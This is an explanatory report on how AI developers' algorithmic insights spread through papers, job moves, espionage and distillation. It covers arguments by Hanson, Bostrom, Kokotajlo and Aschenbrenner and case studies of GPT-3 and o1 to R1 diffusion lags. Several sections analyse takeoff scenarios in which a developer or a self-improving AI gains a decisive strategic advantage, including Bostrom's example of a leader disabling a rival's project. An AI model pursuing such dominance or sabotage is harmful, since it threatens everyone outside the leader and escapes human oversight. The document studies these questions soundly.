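# How algorithmic ideas spread between AI developers, and whether anyone can keep a lead in them

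## What is an algorithmic insight, and by what routes does it leave a developer?

Companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China, improve those systems by buying more computing power, gathering more or better data, and finding better methods. Methods are harder to keep from rivals than data centres are, because a rival can learn a method by reading a paper, hiring an engineer who has used it, or talking to someone who reveals too much. How fast methods spread affects whether any developer can stay ahead for long, and whether one could do so if AI systems took over most of the research.

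*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes common knowledge such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for correcting a network's internal numbers after an error), unless a developer has built it into something proprietary. RAND sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the category ranges from designs that changed the whole field to a prompt format that takes two sentences to explain.

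The definition covers every stage of a model's life. In the main training run, a language model learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. The best-known insight that applies before and during this run is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), read text one word at a time and carried a running memory forward. A transformer lets each word draw directly on the other words around it, so chips can process a whole passage at once. Another training insight came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that, for a fixed amount of computation, developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Researchers call the corrected recipe Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it.

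Post-training insights apply after that main run, and they usually cost little by comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. Inference insights concern how the finished model is run. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

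### Insights, weights, data and outputs

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's core capabilities (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). Anyone who copies the file containing them has a working model the same day, with no research left to do. Someone who obtains an algorithmic insight has no model to run, but can build every later model better, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage. Their example is RLHF. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it went on to train.

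That advantage depends on the recipient. A training recipe is of little use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the group could sell it to someone better equipped. The recipients who affect who leads are therefore mostly the few other developers near the frontier, who already have the machines and staff.

Algorithmic insights also differ from data and outputs. A dataset is an input, and RAND leaves it out of the definition, but a new way of cleaning or choosing data at scale is an insight. Outputs are the text, code or images that a model produces for its users, and a rival can learn from them by distillation. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the standard form, in which engineers train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" across a broad range of inputs. Developers routinely distil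 their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that distils another developer's model copies its behaviour, and may end up with a capable student while knowing little about how the teacher became so good.

Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so stealing or openly releasing a model also spreads a little know-how.

### What an insight is worth

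Researchers put a size on insights by converting them into computing power. Compute efficiency is the performance that a developer gets from a given amount of computation. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the computation, its user stands where a competitor with the old method and three times the hardware would stand. Hence the notion of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

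*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier formally. If an old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C/f(C) to match it, then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Because f is a function of C, the gain can differ between small and large training runs.

According to the figures RAND uses, better algorithms have multiplied effective compute by about three each year, and the physical compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, for a combined growth of about fifteenfold a year. The threefold figure is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher central estimates, between fourfold and eightfold a year depending on the models and the method of comparison. But its widest confidence interval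 runs from no gain to tenfold, so any single rate is uncertain.

The gains also arrive unevenly, which an average rate hides. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, none larger than about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer used computation about 8 times as efficiently at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficiently at a harder one. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the moves to transformers and to Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so the 88 per cent figure deserves caution. If the pattern holds, losing one big insight would matter far more than the average rate suggests, and the insight would help a rival with a large cluster more than one with a small cluster.

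Even if every algorithmic insight spread at once, developers would not be equal, because the leader would lose its advantage in methods but still have more computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets for its money, which depends on both chip prices and how well algorithms use the chips. When either improves for everyone, a given capability gets cheaper, which the paper calls the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvement also lets the biggest spender reach higher performance than before, which the paper calls the performance effect.

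DeepSeek shows that better methods can partly make up for limited hardware, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. RAND's researchers cite public reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. But DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research. Outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

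### What makes an insight easy to lose

How an insight can leave a developer depends first on its size. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an insight like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A competent listener could work out much of the rest. At the other extreme, a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is too long to pass on in conversation. A rival would need the code itself or many of the people who wrote it, and then months to adapt it to different machines.

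In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) supposes that a damaging theft of a month's best algorithmic secrets would involve about one kilobyte of text, compared with two terabytes for a frontier model's weights. He calls this a factor of about a million, but his own numbers give two billion. Both sizes are assumptions, but the gap would still be wide if either were off by a large factor. An insight's size is not a guide to its importance. RAND's researchers found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most valuable insights are among the smallest.

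The number of people who need an insight matters nearly as much. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the engineers who apply a training method have to know it. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer have fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

An insight can exist in several forms at once, each exposed to a different kind of loss. A training recipe, for example, may exist as source code, in an internal document, in slides for management and in its inventors' heads. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and written descriptions leave out, such as a feel for which warning signs in a training run call for a restart. Someone who stole the developer's documents would not get that part, but an engineer who left would take it along.

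Outsiders can also infer some insights from the product. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Even when the details stay hidden, a rival that sees a competitor succeed knows which direction to fund and can stop spending money on dead ends.

Two further properties affect how much a rival gains. Transferability is how easily an insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Some innovations, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out, suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks), and may stay within that firm for that reason alone. Shelf life is how long an insight remains an advantage. It ends when something better comes along or somebody else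 finds the same thing, and RAND's researchers say it could last anywhere from weeks to years.

### How insights travel

Diffusion is the spread of an insight from one developer to others by any route. A leak is diffusion that the originating developer did not intend. The diffusion lag is the time between one developer's first use of an insight and a rival's first working use of it. Hearing of a method does not end the lag, since an engineer may hear of it in January and still be failing to reproduce it in June. Economists call it a spillover when one firm benefits from another's research without paying for it.

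An insight can leave a developer in several ways:

- Its researchers describe the method in a paper, a blog post or a conference talk, or release the code.
- An employee moves to a rival; confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may protect specific information, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, they do not stop general methods and tacit expertise from moving too.
- People at different companies talk, as friends, former colleagues or strangers at the same party.
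- A company or an intelligence service steals it, by breaking into networks or by recruiting, bribing or blackmailing someone inside; the experts RAND consulted worried most about the human side.
- A rival studies the product from outside, or trains its own model on the outputs.
- The developer publishes a model's weights, and others take the design apart.
- A supplier or contractor with access to the developer's information passes it on.

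Independent rediscovery is not on this list, because the rival finds the insight through its own research rather than getting it from the leader. It ends the leader's advantage just as surely, though, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from a leak.

The mix of routes has changed. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues cite this example and conclude that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. This was an informed judgement, and they gave no count of cases. Cases have not become easier to count since then, because outsiders know little about how developers build most of the advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is partly because companies protect their trade secrets. Most evidence about diffusion lags is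 therefore indirect.

### Why a short lag could come to matter more

A lead of a few months is an ordinary commercial advantage while the field moves at its usual pace. It could matter much more during a takeoff, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, largely because AI systems do the AI research. Dean argues that a lead in systems that speed up research can compound, since the leader uses its better systems to find the next insights sooner. In the extreme case, the worry is that one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

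Developers might also keep more of their work private. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models and insiders who leak milestones.

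If methods improve threefold a year, a leader gets about 1.7 times as much out of the same hardware as a rival six months behind, and the rival can close that gap by buying more chips. If automated research made insights arrive ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years did at the old rate, and the gap would be 243-fold, too large to close by buying chips. This calculation assumes that the lag stays at six months, but the lag might shrink if rivals can also copy faster, and the gap would shrink with it.

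## Why might leaks stop any one developer from pulling ahead?

A six-month lag produces a 243-fold gap only if rivals still need six months to catch up when research runs ten times as fast. Whether they would is part of a wider dispute about how long an early lead would last in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. RAND researchers describe two views. On one, rivals invest, imitate and shift resources until the lead is gone, and the only real uncertainty is how long that takes. On the other, AGI could let a leader entrench itself permanently. The researchers add that both sides often argue from intuition and have no shared framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

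For algorithmic insights, the case that leads erode has three steps:

1. AI progress consists of many insights, and no single one is worth much beside all the others.
2. Most insights reach rivals fairly soon after their discovery.
3. A leader therefore has only its recent discoveries to itself, and its advantage in methods stays small.

Suppose a developer finds 50 insights a year and each reaches its rivals after six months. At any time it holds about 25 that nobody else has, and that number doesn't grow even after ten years in the lead. A rival that finds 40 a year, which also leak after six months, holds 20. The leader is five insights ahead, while both companies draw on the hundreds that have already spread.

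### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson made an argument of this kind in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom".

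Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering an investment in a firm named UberTool. The firm plans to develop a set of tools that each help improve the others. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

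The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would make it faster to build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

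A single case is weak evidence, and Engelbart showed his work in public. His failure supports the claim that progress takes many insights, but it doesn't show what a well-funded team could have done by keeping its work secret.

Hanson listed leaks among the factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The more that firms can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best, and the closer together they finish. His term "info leaks" includes information that firms give away on purpose. Shared standards strengthen the effect, because a firm can more easily use what it learns from a competitor that builds things in a similar way. The gap widens if earlier wins help a firm to win again, or if a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less unequal results than the origin of life mainly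 because information had become much leakier, and he expected that to continue.

Yudkowsky agreed that all of these factors mattered, but he put most weight on cumulative advantage and on one he added, "recursivity", which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He argued that natural selection produced human brains and human brains produced science, but science has hardly changed the brain that does the inventing. He thought an AI able to rewrite its own design would also improve the inventor, so each gain would make the next one come sooner. He also expected less sharing than in Engelbart's day, because competitors who believe the first to succeed will take everything have less reason to tell each other what they know.

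Hanson was not persuaded that AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. Later in the debate, he argued that groups of AI systems able to share what they had learned were more likely to make new advances than systems working alone. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

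Much of this disagreement is about how quickly one system might go from below human ability to far above it. Insights have time to spread to other developers through papers, job changes and gossip if this takes years, but not if it takes a few days.

Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* (excerpted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He argued that believers in a sudden local takeover have to assume that a very powerful set of innovations in AI architecture (the overall design of a system) is still undiscovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He gave fifteen reasons to doubt this. In sixty years of AI research, he wrote, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance, and new proposals were becoming rarer. Progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in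 hardware. Brains, like cities and economies, appeared to owe their abilities to many useful details, and most research progress did not come from a few geniuses.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites give much weaker support than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claim about architecture looks weaker now than it did in 2016. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to two insights, one of them the transformer. If that pattern holds for large models, Google might have gained a great deal by keeping the transformer to itself instead of letting its researchers publish it.

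### Bostrom on the gaps between projects

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) accepts that copying helps developers who are behind, but denies that it must help them more as the gap widens. A developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use what the leader has found, either because its researchers no longer understand the work or because it lacks the technical platform the leader's methods run on. A leader far enough ahead might also manage to stop information leaking, or sabotage its competitors.

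Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the second superpower acquired each one between about one and 60 months after the first. He concluded that a gap of a few months to a few years is typical for strategically important projects. Surveillance and globalisation might shorten these gaps, but he doubted that they could eliminate them. Even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need many months to switch from its own approach to a better one.

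Whether such a gap is decisive depends on how quickly the leader advances. In Bostrom's example, one project is six months behind another. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence after twelve months. The follower doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen, so the leader has three months to disable the follower's project before then.

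The example keeps the lag at six months, as though the follower learned nothing from the leader. If diffusion had cut the lag to two months, the follower would have reached its crossover in month eleven, before the leader finished. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

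Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a small project could win mainly through a very fast jump in ability that took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

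### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could pull ahead even without a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that some project or AI would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

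Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage should take between about four months and three years to build. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian, and he offered the comparison as one argument among many.

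Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that a project can get that far ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard each one. It can use its own hoard and everything public, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with. Its rivals may know more in total, but none can use what the others are hiding. If the leader also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, the gap between their hoards keeps growing.

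Leaks and spying would undo a developer's lead, so Kokotajlo's argument depends on how fast they would work. He claimed that research could become 10 to 100 times faster while successful leaking and spying became only a little more common, because people, their institutions and the internet would stay much the same. He was not confident in this, since new technology might make spying easier or harder, and he said he would welcome a thorough study.

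Kokotajlo's argument fails if leaks accelerate as much as progress does. A developer that finds 50 insights a year and loses each after six months holds about 25 that nobody else has. If its research speeds up tenfold and the leaks do not, it finds 500 a year and holds 250. If the leaks speed up tenfold too, it loses each insight after about 18 days and again holds only 25.

Kokotajlo offered two historical cases. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and skills abroad. He explained the difference by saying that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

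Kokotajlo also sketched a takeoff in which the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years. The difference matters because he had argued that a leader needs about thirty years, which six months would equal only if progress ran at least 60 times faster.

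### What a hoarder gives up

Christiano objected in the discussion of the post that a project that hoards its technology will fall behind, because competitors that sell access to theirs will have more money to invest in developing it. He thought AI projects could do without customers in 2019 because they made little of value. Once their technology had a large effect on the economy, projects that traded would grow far faster than those that used their inventions only in-house. If a project's technology did make it much more productive than everyone else, it could dominate by selling products in the usual way.

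Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold in the long run, but he thought the relevant period might last only a few years. He had already pointed to DeepMind, which had never made a profit and, he believed, was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Investors or governments might gladly fund a project that seemed close to human-level AI. He also argued that one secretive company can learn from the rest of the world while giving little back, because there are so many other people and groups that some will always publish, leak or sell what they know.

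Rivals could try to unite and share their research with each other but not with the leader. Kokotajlo thought such an alliance would be hard to form. It would also have to keep secrets across many organisations, and if it succeeded, it would itself be a single project with a large stock of unshared research.

Kokotajlo and Christiano were each partly right about the money. Kokotajlo granted that a company will sell the use of a technology whenever it can do so without revealing how to build it. AI developers can largely do this, because customers reach the model over the internet and never see the training methods. Selling access therefore reveals less than Christiano's objection suggests, although rivals can still train their own models on the outputs.

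The two men ended closer to agreement. Christiano had doubts about a company pulling ahead technologically, but he said he could well imagine a major world power doing so and winning a war easily, in less and less time as progress accelerated.

### The error Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument because he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of insights the leader has hoarded and the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present position. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had spotted the mistake. He recommended leaving the post out of a review of the forum's best writing from 2019.

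Suppose the leader has 100 insights that the runner-up lacks, and the runner-up gains 100 new ones a year. The leader is then one year ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the runner-up gains 1,000 a year, and the same 100 insights put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

The leader's hoard would grow as well, and the effect on its lead depends on how much of its progress comes from its own discoveries. Kokotajlo first supposed that every project hoards everything, and compared two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposed that the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars along. The distance still grows slightly,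 but the time between the cars shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo had argued that a shorter lead would be enough during the takeoff, but leads would also shrink, and the two effects roughly cancel. If a three-year lead shrinks to under four months while progress speeds up tenfold, it is still worth about three years at the old pace, and by his reading of history a leader needs thirty. Keeping the full three years through the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

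Kokotajlo still held that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He also thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying depend on social arrangements that change slowly, so hoarding ideas would become easier as research sped up. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

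Another commenter asked whether power depends on the lead in insights rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". But counting insights does not clearly fix the argument, because 100 private insights probably matter less when both sides already share 10,000 than when they share 200.

### Aschenbrenner on secrets and clusters

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America's algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that compute efficiency was improving a little over threefold a year. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to having about ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He expected American developers to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets. But he guessed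 that American export controls on chips raised the cost of computation for Chinese developers only about threefold, so a year's worth of leaked insights would be enough to offset the controls.

Aschenbrenner gave a further reason, which is harder to express as an amount of computing power. He believed that developers were running out of text to train on and were working on methods to replace simple scaling, so a rival without those methods would be stuck however many chips it bought.

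Aschenbrenner thought insights leaked as readily as Hanson would have expected. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that they talked at parties. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. But he thought companies and governments could change the leak rate. Perhaps only dozens of people at a developer need the details of any one breakthrough. His model was the quantitative trading firm, whose staff could destroy its advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor but mostly keep quiet. He based this comparison on what people had told him.

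Developers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, and he thought this was why so many companies had good models. Since the leaders had stopped publishing, he expected them to move well ahead of the rest unless their secrets leaked immediately. Outsiders can partly test this prediction by checking whether the gaps have grown. If the gaps have stayed small, rivals must be keeping up through leaks, rediscovery, distillation or higher spending, and each of those explanations has different consequences for a takeoff.

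### Which premises are matters of fact

If progress comes from many small insights and each one leaks quickly, any one developer will have only a small share of them to itself at a time. Researchers can check these premises by looking at whether past gains came from a few large insights or many small ones, and by measuring how long techniques took to reach other developers. The averages may hide a good deal, since some insights are much easier to pass on than others.

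Nobody knows yet whether leaks would keep pace with research that ran ten or a hundred times faster. Ideas probably wouldn't spread much faster through hiring and friendships. Developers might rebuild methods from rough descriptions faster if AI systems did the engineering. Independent rediscovery would speed up along with research, so an insight could lose its value sooner even if nobody leaked anything.

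In principle, researchers could also measure what share of its progress a leader makes in-house and keeps to itself, and Kokotajlo's correction makes that share especially important. The length of lead needed to dominate the world is much harder to measure, and the estimates so far come from comparisons with old wars and fleets.

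## How long have AI techniques taken to reach rival developers?

Outsiders can seldom measure a diffusion lag directly, because they rarely know when a developer first used an insight or when a rival first got it working. They do know when each company published a paper or launched a product. The two measures are related:

lag = gap between the two launches + time the leader kept its version private − time the rival kept its version private

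The gap between launches therefore equals the lag only if both companies waited equally long before launching. The table lists the cases with the most reliable dates. The gap column counts from the first public sign that the leader had the technique, because the date of first use is usually unknown.

| Technique and first user | First known use | First public sign | First working equivalent at a rival | Gap | Route, where known |
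|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model (OpenAI's GPT-3) | About October 2019, a rough guess | May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | OpenAI's paper, added to DeepMind's own work |
| The same | The same | The same | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | OpenAI's paper and open-source training software |
| Protein structure prediction (DeepMind's AlphaFold 2) | Unknown | Late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, from an academic team, July 2021; less accurate | About 7 months | An outline of the design |
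| Reasoning through reinforcement learning (OpenAI's o1) | Unknown | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 4 months | Disputed |
| The same | Unknown | The same | An internal model at Anthropic; hearsay | About 2 weeks | Unknown |

### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, which was far larger than its earlier language models. The fullest account of how rivals caught up is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He found that a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, existed seven months after GPT-3's paper. An equally good model that outside researchers could download, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. OPT-175B only just counted as equally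 good, because it was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, right at Cottier's chosen cut-off.

The seven months run from GPT-3's paper to the date on Gopher's model card, a fact sheet that developers publish with a model. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, a year after building it, so the gap between the two papers was 19 months. OpenAI had held GPT-3 back too. Cottier guessed, with little confidence, that its training had ended seven months before the paper, which would make the diffusion lag from one model's completion to the other's 14 months. The gap between these two models is therefore 7, 14 or 19 months, depending on which dates one compares.

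Most of the 23 months between GPT-3's paper and OPT's passed before Meta's team started work. Cottier estimated that the team had a trained model 78 days after starting the project and published about four months later. Work would then have begun around October 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3's paper. Waiting also made the project cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for OPT, including experiments and failed attempts, cost about $6 million, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

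### Why followers needed chips more than ideas

Cottier concluded that limited access to computing power held followers back most, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train such large models. He based this ranking partly on costs. In an average project to build a model like GPT-3, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (his range was 3 to 81 times) and about 31 times as much as assembling the raw text. Followers spent very little to get the ideas, because OpenAI's paper gave the design and the main settings, and other groups published software for training at that scale.

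He was also 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's paper, every publicly known model of its kind came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included such a company. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to reproduce GPT-3 and failed. A cloud company gave it free use of chips, but not enough of them, and it ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. One of its lead contributors put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40 to 50 per cent, so the shortage of chips may not have been the only obstacle.

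Cost does not explain every long delay. Meta could have paid to replicate GPT-3 well before late 2021, so its wait probably had more to do with priorities. Cottier's cost comparison also counts only salaries, not the difficulty of finding people with the right experience.

The explanation is different for the richest rivals, Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked only an understanding of how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with size. They learned this as soon as OpenAI published. He guessed that learning of GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that the company had already begun building larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A former Google engineer found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but did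 not think it had surprised researchers.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to work through a problem at length before answering. The technique reached competitors in about four months. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from the institute Epoch AI, estimates that this kind of training is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. On the tests used in the paper, that may exceed the gain from the transformer.

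The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times. A simple program checks each final answer and gives it a score, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. How strongly it does so depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

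If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write worked solutions, and the developer does not need a second large model to judge the attempts.

DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model it had already built. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, against 74.4 per cent for OpenAI's September version of o1. The model remained well behind o1 at competitive programming and mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek then added a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. Guo and colleagues report that the result, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's 17 December 2024 version of o1.

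DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1 first appeared and 34 days after the version of o1 that it matched. By late November 2024, DeepSeek was already showing a preview model that it claimed was as good as the September version of o1. But that version was much weaker than the full o1, which OpenAI was still training when it released the September version.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company first had the technique working. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said years of research had gone into o1 and much of it had led nowhere. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at the company trying to make models better at mathematics, and he became convinced when he saw a model identify its own mistake and backtrack. Neither man said when that happened, so the four-month gap does not include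 any head start OpenAI had before launching o1.

### How DeepSeek could have caught up

DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning in 2023 and 2024, including the group-scoring method it later used for R1, so its engineers did not have to learn the main algorithm from OpenAI.

They may still have needed to know that the approach would pay off. Guo and colleagues credit o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. They write that none of the earlier methods other researchers had tried, such as scoring every step of a solution or searching through a tree of possible moves, had matched its general reasoning performance. Once o1 existed, a company could devote more of its chips to this general direction with much less fear of wasting them.

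DeepSeek may also have learned from o1's answers. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek says that the base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add such answers on purpose. The Decoder, a technology news site, noticed that many of R1's weaknesses matched those OpenAI had reported for o1. The match doesn't prove that R1 learned from o1, because two companies that train models in the same way would probably get similar faults.

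Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. Moonshot claimed that the model matched or beat o1 and R1, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reported. Both companies rewarded their models for reaching correct answers after long reasoning, but Moonshot used a different algorithm to adjust its model. If both had stolen the same recipe, their methods would probably share more details. The difference suggests that each company worked out its own method once it knew the general direction, though both could still have picked up the same hints.

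Anthropic may have reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, according to a word-of-mouth claim reported in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *DeepSeek Don't Panic* says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in early 2025 that the company was developing such models internally. Its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in late February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, the gap between launches is about five months longer than Anthropic took to get the technique working. Two weeks is so short that Anthropic may already have been working on the technique before o1 was announced in September 2024.

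### Knowing that it can be done

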